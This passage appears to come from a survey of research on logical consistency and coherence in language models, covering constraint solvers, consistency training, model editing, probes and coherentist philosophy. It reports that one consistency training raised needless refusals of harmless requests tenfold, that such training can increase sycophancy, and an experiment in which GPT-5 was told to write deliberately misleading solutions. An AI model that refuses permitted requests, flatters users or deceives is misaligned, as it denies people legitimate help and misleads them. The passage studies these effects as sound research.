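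Suppose Macaw has accepted "a swallow is a bird" with confidence 0.9 and "a swallow is a fish" with confidence 0.6, and the penalty for breaking the rule that nothing is both is 1. If the factor is 1, the penalty for overturning the second answer is only 0.6, so the solver overturns it. BeliefBank can also attach three stored beliefs to each new question as reminders. Kassner and colleagues report that the solver and the reminders improved both consistency and accuracy. But if Macaw had been more confident about the fish than the bird, the solver would have kept the wrong answer and overturned the right one.

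BeliefBank also needs people to supply the rules. Mitchell and colleagues avoid this in ConCoRD, which uses a second model to judge whether answers support or contradict one another before the solver runs. Calanzone and colleagues tested Macaw with and without ConCoRD on the BeliefBank data. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which is high only if a model accepts most of the true statements and few of the false ones. Adding ConCoRD to Macaw raised the F1 score from 0.81 to 0.91, and the share of applicable rules that the answers obeyed from 0.83 to 0.91.

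A solver can make answers agree only if it considers them together, so it offers no guarantee across separate calls, as *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) points out. Suppose one user asks whether a swallow is a fish and whether it has gills. Macaw answers yes to both, and the solver changes nothing. Another user asks whether a swallow is a fish and whether it is a bird, and this time the solver changes the answer about fish to no. Each user gets consistent answers, but the two users get opposite answers to the same question. The system could avoid this by keeping every answer in one store, as BeliefBank does, but the solver then has to handle a growing set of beliefs.

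Dragonevskiy tried a similar repair on credences, replacing a model's incoherent credences with coherent ones close to them. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% for pairs of a statement and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% for pairs of paraphrases. Accuracy can fall even though moving to the nearest coherent credences always reduces squared error, because accuracy here depends only on which side of 0.5 a credence falls. If a true statement has a credence of 0.55 in one phrasing and 0.25 in another, one of the two answers is right. Averaging them to 0.40 lowers the total squared error from 0.765 to 0.720 but makes both answers wrong.

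### Training on known rules

Calanzone and colleagues instead build the rules into training, so that the model needs no solver afterwards. For each rule, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's answers obey it. Suppose the rule is that flowers are mortal, and a model has a credence of 0.9 that a daffodil is a flower and 0.6 that a daffodil is mortal. The answers break the rule only if the model accepts that a daffodil is a flower and rejects that it is mortal. If the two answers are independent, this has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the probability of obeying the rule is 0.64 and the penalty is about 0.45.

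Training can reduce this penalty either by raising the credence that daffodils are mortal or by lowering the credence that they are flowers. To prevent the second outcome, Calanzone and colleagues add known facts to the rules. If the training data include the fact that a daffodil is a flower, the model must accept both statements to satisfy the rules. The probability that it accepts both is 0.54, and the penalty is smallest when both credences are 1.

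They trained Macaw with known facts about seven animals and plants and then tested it on 85 others. It did better than ConCoRD, with an F1 score of 0.96, and obeyed 99% of the applicable rules. It also answered the test questions faster, in about 40 minutes compared with 61 for ConCoRD. Ordinary training on the same facts, without the rules, gave an F1 score of only 0.03. About 90% of the facts were statements labelled false, so the model learned to reject almost everything. But training with the rules only had an advantage when there was little data. When the researchers used 75% of a larger set of facts that included the conclusions of the rules, ordinary training did at least as well, with an F1 score of 0.97 and 98% of the rules obeyed.

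The rules can also interfere with each other. Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, now a very old model, on different combinations of rules. In the table below, "implications obeyed" is measured against the model's own answers, and "negations obeyed" is the share of statements that the model answered differently from their negations.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Accuracy (F1) | Implications obeyed | Negations obeyed |
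|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Negation rules | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Implication rules and known facts | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model trained on implications scored very well on accuracy and implications, but it gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. Training on negations alone made the model worse at implications. Training on both gave the best average over all the tests, 0.80, compared with 0.55 for a Llama 2 model ten times the size that had neither kind of training. But the model trained on both was less accurate than the one trained on implications, and it still broke about a quarter of the implications. A developer who tests only the constraints used in training could easily miss damage to the others.

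The penalty also treats some coherent credences as faulty. A model that has a credence of 0.5 in a statement and 0.5 in its negation is coherent. But the calculation treats the two answers as independent, so it gives a probability of only 0.5 that exactly one is true, as the rule requires. The penalty disappears only when the model is certain that one statement is true and the other is false. Arbitrage profit, by contrast, is zero for all coherent credences. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence can bias what the model learns. This matters more when a model ought to be uncertain than when the facts are settled.

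The method also depends on the rules being correct. One example is the rule that if an albatross is a bird, it can fly. This is correct for albatrosses, but a model that extended it to all birds would become consistently wrong about penguins.

### Changing one fact and its consequences

Developers sometimes want to correct a single fact in a model without retraining it from scratch. They can adjust the weights until the model gives the new answer, but any answers that depended on the old one should change too. Calanzone and colleagues note that current editing methods don't guarantee this. Because the model has no shared record, an edit can change one answer without affecting the computations that produce related answers.

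Pres and colleagues express the requirement as a constraint on pairs of answers. In their example, a model that learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan should then reject the claim that the Meiji era occurred during Japan's feudal period. But their formula requires opposite answers to any two statements that contradict each other, which is too strong because both can be false. Both statements about Meiji are false, so before the edit, the formula would penalise a model for correctly rejecting them. Thagard and Verbeurgt's negative constraint had the same problem with the trips to Paris and London.

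Even a correct constraint may not determine which other beliefs a model should change after an edit. Suppose a model believes that a sparrow is a bird and that if it is a bird, it has feet, and someone edits the model to believe that sparrows have no feet. The model can restore consistency by giving up either of its earlier beliefs, and logic alone doesn't determine which. In *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing*, Hase and colleagues (2024) argue that editing is a case of belief revision, an old and unresolved problem in philosophy. They suggest comparing edited models with an ideal Bayesian agent, whose earlier credences determine how all its other credences should change. Researchers can then say exactly where an edited model goes wrong. Outside an artificial test, though, nobody knows what those earlier credences should be.

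Akyürek and colleagues (2024) take a more practical approach called deductive closure training. The model itself generates statements that follow from a fact or contradict it, then trains on a mutually consistent selection of them. This extends a change beyond a single answer, but only to consequences that the model generates and evaluates correctly.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

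Pres and colleagues propose a more general method. Trainers put related questions to a model separately and score the answers as a group, for example with 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not. They add this score to the ordinary training objective. The questions could be paraphrases, or the same question from users with different opinions. Trainers don't need to know the correct answers, but they do need a judge of consistency. Pres and colleagues argue that another language model can be the judge, because recognising a contradiction is easier than producing consistent answers.

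A model may learn to avoid contradiction by committing to nothing. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues want to keep the ordinary training objective or otherwise stop the model from moving too far from its original behaviour. They also concede that forcing answers to agree may hurt performance when the right answer depends on context. They cite a finding by Africa and Mani (2026) that, in models built for testing, consistency training can increase sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

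In *Self-CTRL*, a separate experimental paper, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) apply the method to what models say about themselves. They have a model describe how it behaves in one context, observe what it does in another, and use reinforcement learning to make the two more consistent. The training can change the description, the behaviour or both.

Their first experiment used 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. They trained a model to imitate flips of every coin, but taught it to state the chance of heads for only 50 of them. For 40 of the others, they then rewarded the model for stating a chance that matched the flips it generated. They tested the model on the last ten coins, using a score that is 1 when the stated chances match the model's flips perfectly and 0 when they do no better than a constant guess. The score rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model taught the true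 chances for the 40 coins scored 0.62, so rewarding agreement worked about as well here as supplying the correct answers.

The second experiment was about refusing harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct said it would not respond to requests involving discrimination, but when a user asked for an argument that non-Western thinkers should be ignored, it wrote one. After Pres and colleagues trained its descriptions to fit its behaviour, another model used the descriptions to write requests that Llama should refuse. Llama refused 92% of them, up from 36%. When the researchers instead changed the behaviour to fit the descriptions, the success rate of attempts to get harmful content fell from 15% to 0.5%, but the share of harmless requests that Llama refused rose from 1% to 10%. The researchers call this a small shift, although many users would notice a tenfold increase in needless refusals.

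Without extra safeguards, the model tended to describe its principle in every situation as "be safe". This was hard to contradict, since the model could count whatever it did as safe, but it was useless for predicting what the model would do. Pres and colleagues therefore required each description to specify what the model would and would not produce. They also used a panel of model judges with opposing ethical views, because only a vague rule would divide the panel. When they trained behaviour, they added a penalty for needless refusals. The choice of examples also mattered. Another model, Qwen3-8B, complied with so many requests that its descriptions had few refusals to explain, so a vague description could score as well as a precise one.

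### Training against a bettor

Andrews suggests using arbitrage profit as a training penalty but does not test the idea. Dragonevskiy tested a limited version, in which the bettor can combine only two answers at a time.

Before training anything, Dragonevskiy measured whether models were incoherent enough to justify the effort. He planned to stop if the median arbitrage profit within a single question format was below 0.05 for every model. All four medians were below that, at 0.024, 0.000 and 0.0001 for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 0.019 for SmolLM3-3B. He accepted this result for the measure he had chosen, but then looked at the data in other ways.

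The median hid much larger problems. A bettor could make an average sure profit of 0.151 against the smallest Qwen model, and 0.064 against the largest, by comparing its answers to a yes/no question in Russian with its answers to the same question in true/false form in English. The 3-billion-parameter model did best, at 0.021, so larger models were not always more consistent. The largest one was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but not about which of two mountains was higher or which of two rivers was longer. The gap between formats is the sort of failure the theorem about the two writers predicts. But it is weak evidence for the theorem, because he found the gap only after seeing the data and the models had also been trained beyond text prediction.

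He therefore wrote down new success criteria and began a training experiment with the smallest Qwen model. One group of runs trained only on facts, and another added the bettor's profit to the penalty. The bettor could bet against a statement and its negation, or against the same statement in two formats.

Training with the bettor reduced its median profit on negations to 0.003, compared with 0.237 for the untrained model and 0.331 after training on facts alone. But two of the four runs collapsed, and their accuracy on simple chains of reasoning fell to chance. In one form of collapse, the model gave everything a credence of about 0.5. In the other, it gave extreme credences that were consistent with each other but no longer had much relation to the truth. The bettor can't make money from either kind of model, so training to reduce its profit doesn't discourage either form of collapse.

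The next experiment added an accuracy term, the squared difference between the model's credence and the truth for statements whose truth was known. He also reduced the weight on the bettor's profit from 1 to 0.3 and increased the number of runs to ten. Eight runs avoided collapse, the minimum he had set. Average accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, slightly above the 83.2% for training on facts alone. A later experiment removed the bettor and kept the accuracy term to find out which of the two was responsible for these results.

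| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Median profit on negations | Average profit between formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and accuracy term | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, accuracy term and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The accuracy term alone more than halved the profit on negations, which makes sense because it directly teaches the model that the negation of a true statement is false. But it did nothing for consistency between formats, where only the bettor helped. A model that learned the truth perfectly would give the same answer in every format, but these models were far from perfect, so having the penalty compare the formats directly made a large difference.

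It is less clear that the accuracy term prevented the collapse. In another four runs, Dragonevskiy kept the accuracy term but restored the full weight on the bettor's profit. The models still reasoned well, so the lower weight was not essential. However, in the new experiments Dragonevskiy also saved the model every 200 steps and kept the version with the best combination of accuracy and consistency on a separate set of questions. This selection rule could make a run look stable by choosing a version from before it collapsed. A fair test would use the same rule without the accuracy term.

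The improvement extended to some things the bettor had not tested. Training on facts alone made the model less coherent about chains such as "A is taller than B, B is taller than C", while training against the bettor made it more coherent than it had been at the start. The method also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, from another model family, where the profit between formats fell from 0.125 to 0.061. When Dragonevskiy tested that model with negations phrased in a new way, the median profit rose from almost zero to 0.005, still much lower than the 0.126 for training on facts alone.

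In these experiments the bettor used a fixed formula that someone had to write for each type of bet. Dragonevskiy also trained a small network to choose its own bets from a mixture of genuine opportunities and decoys, where the claimed logical relation between two statements was false. The network received the prices and some surface features of the sentences, but not which bets were genuine. By the end of training, it placed about 75% of its stakes on genuine bets, up from about half, and the model trained against it became roughly as consistent as with the fixed formula. This addresses the problem of listing constraints only slightly, because the program that set up each problem still needed information about which constraints were genuine.

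The results were weaker at 7 billion parameters. Profit on negations fell from 0.118 to zero, but profit between formats fell only from 0.059 to 0.030, just short of Dragonevskiy's target of halving it. One of the four runs collapsed, with 51.3% accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed the standard for stability. In a small follow-up, he either halved the weight on the bettor's profit or increased the weight on accuracy, and none of the four new runs collapsed. This suggests that the settings need adjusting for each model size, but two runs per setting are too few to be confident.

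Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model also had credences close to 0 or 1 for almost everything, and this overconfidence may explain much of its low score in the original measurement. All the training and test questions came from similar templates, and Dragonevskiy did not test whether the gains carry over to ordinary text. He also kept the success criteria in his own files instead of registering them with an outside body, so readers cannot verify when he wrote them.

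## Whether consistency is a guide to truth

Dragonevskiy's collapsed training runs showed that a model can become consistent without becoming accurate. Consistency alone leaves too many possibilities open. For example, ten logically independent yes/no questions have 1,024 consistent sets of answers, but only one set is entirely right, and one is wrong on every question.

Coherentists are philosophers who think a belief is justified by fitting with the person's other beliefs. They face an old problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* calls the alternative systems objection. For any coherent system of beliefs, there could be others that are just as coherent and contradict it. Most influential coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience, such as observations or memories. Consistency can then be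 evidence of truth if the source of the beliefs was already somewhat reliable.

### When agreement is evidence

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and we ask it separately whether P is true and whether not-P is true. If its errors on the two questions are independent, both answers are right with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04. In the remaining cases, the model contradicts itself. Consistent answers are therefore right with probability 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. For a model that is right half the time, the same calculation gives 0.5, so consistency is no evidence of truth. For a model that is right 40% of the time, it gives about 0.31, so consistent answers are less likely to be right than a single answer.

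In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis made a similar point about unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Suppose one of ten equally likely suspects committed a crime, and each witness names the culprit 20% of the time and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. If one witness names John, the probability that he did it is 0.2. If two name him, it rises to 0.36, and if three do, to 0.56, because mistaken witnesses rarely pick the same person.

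Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that agreement among witnesses can support a claim even if the witnesses have no credibility to begin with. Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson later proved that it can't, under standard definitions of independence and credibility. If one report doesn't change the probability that John is guilty, the witness must be equally likely to make it whether or not John is guilty. If the witnesses are also independent given John's guilt or innocence, their combined reports are equally likely either way, so they don't change the probability either. Twenty witnesses who named suspects at random and all happened to name John would leave his probability of guilt at 0.1.

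Huemer has since rejected his own argument. He now prefers other definitions of independence, under which agreement between individually worthless reports can raise the probability of what they say. But he has shown only that this can happen, not that it always does, and the standard definition is very widely used outside this debate.

Independence is a hard condition for a language model to meet, because its answers about P and not-P come from the same weights, learned from the same text, so one misconception can make both answers wrong. If the 80% model always made its mistakes in pairs, its answers would always be consistent and the probability that they were right would still be 0.8.

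### Why greater coherence need not mean greater probability

One might still hope that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true. Coherence here means mutual support, which comes in degrees. Shogenji's measure is one way to quantify it. David Glass and Olsson proposed another, which divides the probability that all the propositions are true by the probability that at least one is.

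Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence that depends only on the probabilities of the propositions always ranks the more probable set higher. This holds even when the witnesses are independent and somewhat credible, and everything else is equal, including how reliable the witnesses are and how likely the reports were to be jointly true beforehand.

Their proof compares sets of three propositions. The two sets below give a simple example of the same kind. Here x is how often a witness asserts a false proposition relative to a true one, so a small x means a reliable witness.

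| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial probability that all three are true | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Exactly one is false | 0.3 | 0 |
| Exactly two are false | 0 | 0.9 |
| All three are false | 0.6 | 0 |
| Probability that all are true after the reports, if x = 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| The same, if x = 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Each false proposition multiplies the probability of the reports by x, so the final probability is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3x + 0.6x³) for set 1 and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9x²) for set 2. If the three propositions are equally likely to be the odd one out, set 1 is more coherent on both Shogenji's measure (3.7 for set 1, 1.6 for set 2) and the overlap measure (0.25 and 0.10). Yet with reliable witnesses, set 2 is more likely to be true, because it can be false only if two witnesses are wrong at once. With unreliable witnesses, set 1 is more likely to be true. A measure that doesn't depend on reliability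 must therefore rank the sets wrongly in one of the two cases.

Olsson proved a similar theorem in 2005 using two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. He varied how probable their claim was beforehand and let their agreement change the estimate of their reliability. Some critics respond that the comparison should hold more factors equal. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that adding enough such conditions would make coherence a guide to truth by definition.

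These theorems rule out a general law that higher coherence means higher probability, but they don't rule out a tendency. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, higher coherence came with higher probability in most cases, for almost all the established measures. The theorems also don't affect the use of inconsistency to detect errors.

### Treating a loss of coherence as a warning

In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos travelling faster than light. Most of their colleagues suspected an error because the result conflicted with relativity, and investigators later found a faulty cable connection. But the same suspicion of conflicting results delayed a correction to Robert Millikan's 1913 value for the charge of the electron. Later experimenters often got better values but dismissed them as outliers because they differed from his.

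Trpin and Justin use these cases to motivate a simulation in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*. Agents try to learn how likely it is that the sky is cloudy, that it rains, that a sprinkler is on and that the grass is wet. They know which of these events influence which, but not how strongly. In each of 50 rounds they receive 100 observations. Ordinary agents always update on the new evidence. Coherence-seeking agents reject it if the most probable state of the world would be less coherent after updating than before. Both kinds of agent have a single probability distribution throughout, so they remain probabilistically coherent and can lose coherence only in the sense of mutual support.

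Trpin and Justin measured error as the divergence between an agent's final distribution and the true one. When 30% of observed values were randomly wrong and the agents' initial probabilities were within 0.05 of the truth, the coherence-seeking agents' error was lower by 0.59. When only 5% of values were wrong and the initial probabilities could be off by up to 0.4, their error was higher by 0.08. In a separate test, where some observations came from a biased source instead of containing random errors, the coherence-seeking agents did no better in any setting and usually did slightly worse. In one example, a coherence-seeking agent moved away from the truth while an ordinary agent moved towards it.

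The large benefit under heavy noise may have little to do with coherence. An agent that starts out nearly right and then receives very poor data would also do well by ignoring all of it. Trpin and Justin attribute the benefit to the filter's conservatism and conclude that coherence has no epistemic authority of its own.

### Searching a model for consistent features

Some researchers use consistency in place of labels, hoping to find out what a model knows about questions that people can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, argued that truth has consistency properties that few other features inside a language model share. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe on pairs of texts such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". For each pair, the probe turns the model's activations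 into two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe that satisfies the first by giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, even though they are coherent. Before training, the researchers adjust the activations so that the probe can't simply detect whether a text ends in "Yes" or "No". The method also needs a way to decide which of the probe's two classes means "true", because swapping them doesn't affect consistency.

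Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes/no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to every question that mentions an animal, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 to every other question. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero. They also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that any probe can be turned into one for an arbitrary property without changing its loss, by replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the probe's classification differs from the one based on that property.

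The proofs don't show that training will find such a probe, or that a simple probe can detect every property in the activations. Both depend on which features are prominent, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review in a set, and trained probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that is now very old. The probes' accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes identified the random word perfectly.

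In a less artificial test, the prompt described a character called Alice who classified texts correctly except when they were about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while classifying other texts well. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

The consistency condition also seems to have contributed little to CCS's successes, which apparently came mostly from using pairs of contrasting texts. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which the activations vary most and ignores consistency, made similar predictions. Scott Emmons had already calculated from the original results that it was about 97–98% as effective as CCS.

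Adding more constraints, for example on conjunctions, would be an obvious improvement. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to remove silly features like "Banana" but not the beliefs of simulated people, because those beliefs can satisfy the same constraints as knowledge. They acknowledge that this is speculation about future methods, but it is plausible because predicting internet text requires a model to represent what many different groups believe. The alternative systems objection then applies inside a single network.

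### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM), from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looks for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from all the others. If y₁, …, yₙ are the labels, the method tries to maximise

log P(y₁ | all other labels) + … + log P(yₙ | all other labels),

where the probabilities come from the language model. It also removes contradictions among related examples. The version for large datasets works as follows:

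1. The model labels every example, and a program replaces any contradictory labels with consistent ones that the model finds probable.
2. The program divides the examples into several parts, keeping related examples together.
3. For each part, it trains a copy of the model on all the other parts, uses that copy to relabel the part, and again removes contradictions.
4. It merges the new labels, trains the model on them, and repeats the process.

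Without the contradiction step, the easiest labels to predict would be "true" for everything. The step rules this out if the examples include a claim and its negation. But labelling every claim by whether most people believe it could still be both consistent and predictable.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICM matched the performance of training on correct labels. On the tasks tested, the most predictable labelling must therefore have been close to the true one. This is a much better practical result than CCS achieved in the experiments with distracting features, but researchers could confirm it only because they had the right answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) sets stricter rules for such tests. During training, a method may not use any information about which prominent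 features other than truth are in the data, how many examples are true, or whether every example has an objective answer. Nobody would have that information on tasks beyond human ability. The paper also considers combining unlabelled hard examples with labelled easy ones, so that the search would be partly guided by answers known to be correct.

### Coherence as compressibility

Qiu and colleagues offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

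log₂ P(y₁) + log₂ P(y₂ | y₁) + log₂ P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

This is the logarithm of the joint probability that a model gives to all the answers. Each answer is conditioned only on earlier ones, whereas ICM conditions each on all the others. ICM therefore takes more computation and is limited to tasks with a few possible answers. "Coherence" here means something different from the working definition. Many sets of answers can be free of contradictions, and this measure is highest for the set that the model gives the highest probability as a whole.

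In one example, a model predicts which sauces someone uses. Mayonnaise on both burgers and fries has a probability of 0.3, while mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries has a probability of 0.175. Taken separately, mustard is the more likely choice for burgers and ketchup for fries, at 0.35 each against 0.3 for mayonnaise. But mayonnaise on both has a coherence of −1.74, compared with −2.51 for the other pair. Without the minus sign, these numbers are the lengths in bits of the shortest descriptions of the answers, so maximising coherence means finding the most compressible answers.

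One can search for coherent answers by repeatedly picking a question and having the model answer it again, given its current answers to the others. Qiu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this process visits each set of answers in proportion to its joint probability, and that adjusting a setting makes it concentrate more strongly on the most probable sets. Debate between two copies of a model is a special case with two questions, where each copy revises its argument in response to the other's.

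The theory connects coherence to accuracy through labelled examples. Suppose we have N random questions with correct labels, and a set of answers that takes L bits to describe. Leaving out a term for how certain we want to be, the difference between the answers' accuracy on those N questions and their accuracy overall is at most about √(L/N). With 1,000 labels, a 10-bit description limits the difference to 0.1. A 1,000-bit description limits it to 1, which is uninformative because two accuracies can never differ by more than 1. Compressibility makes it less likely that the answers fit the labels by luck, but it doesn't make them right if they fit badly.

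Qiu and colleagues also prove that the best model for measuring description length is the one closest to the distribution that the true answers come from. "Best" means maximising a guaranteed minimum accuracy in very unlucky cases, under an assumption they call strong. When there are no separate labels, the theory relies on what the model learned in earlier training. They conjecture that maximising coherence alone is then equivalent to balancing it against accuracy on labels, but give only an informal argument for this.

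A simple case shows the dependence on the pretrained model. Suppose a model's training text contains two views of a topic, and the model gives probability 0.6 to a complete set of popular myths and 0.4 to the complete truth. The myths take 0.74 bits to describe and the truth takes 1.32, so maximising coherence selects the myths. But if someone supplies a single correct answer that the myths contradict, all the other true answers follow from it with probability 1, so coherence can spread credibility that is already there, as with the witnesses.

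Qiu and colleagues respond to this sort of worry by arguing that pretraining already makes most coherent falsehoods improbable, because they conflict with so much else in the data. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth. Their argument is reasonable for well-documented subjects, but much weaker for common misconceptions or unsettled questions.

They also tested whether coherence can expose deception. GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately misleading solutions to groups of about five related maths problems, and a small model with 0.6 billion parameters scored how probable they were. The small model rated the misleading solutions as more probable when it scored each one alone, but it raised its estimates more for the honest ones when it considered related solutions together. This is encouraging, because the small model could hardly have understood the mathematics. However,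 GPT-5 was instructed to be wrong and convincing, and a deceiver that made all its false solutions fit together might be much harder to catch.

### Correlation across models

The more coherent models in Andrews and Sarkar's study tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. A common cause could explain this correlation, so it does not establish that making a model more coherent will make it more accurate.

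Suppose a weak model answers 60% of questions correctly and a strong one 95%, each with independent errors. If we ask both models about P and not-P, the weak model is consistent 52% of the time and the strong one about 90%. The strong model is more consistent because it makes fewer errors. Now suppose we make the weak model answer the question about P and then give the opposite answer about not-P. It is now always consistent, but still only 60% accurate. If we instead leave the weak model unchanged and accept only its consistent pairs of answers, about 69% of those pairs are right, although we have to discard almost half of all pairs.

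For credences, moving to the nearest coherent ones does guarantee a lower squared error, but the correlation doesn't tell us how much lower.

Qiu and colleagues report another correlation across models, between coherence and ratings on LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The correlation is based on only eight models, and the ratings reflect what people prefer as well as what is true. It also depended on which model measured the coherence. The correlation improved with the size of the measuring model, most for models trained only to predict text and least for models trained further on human preferences.

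A better test is to increase one model's coherence and see whether its accuracy changes. Qiu and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, on sets of 100 school maths problems. After the model had spent 40 rounds revising its answers in light of one another, its average accuracy had risen from 24.9% to 35.6%. This is evidence that pursuing coherence can improve accuracy. But the model was scored on the same problems whose answers it was revising, and its developer, Meta, reports 44.4% on this benchmark with a different way of prompting, so the procedure may have recovered ability the model already had.

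Earlier runs, in which the revisions depended only on the model's current answers, were unstable, and the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow range. The researchers suspect the process had moved towards answers that were highly coherent but performed badly. They made it more stable by drawing each new answer from either the model's original setup or the current one, with equal probability.
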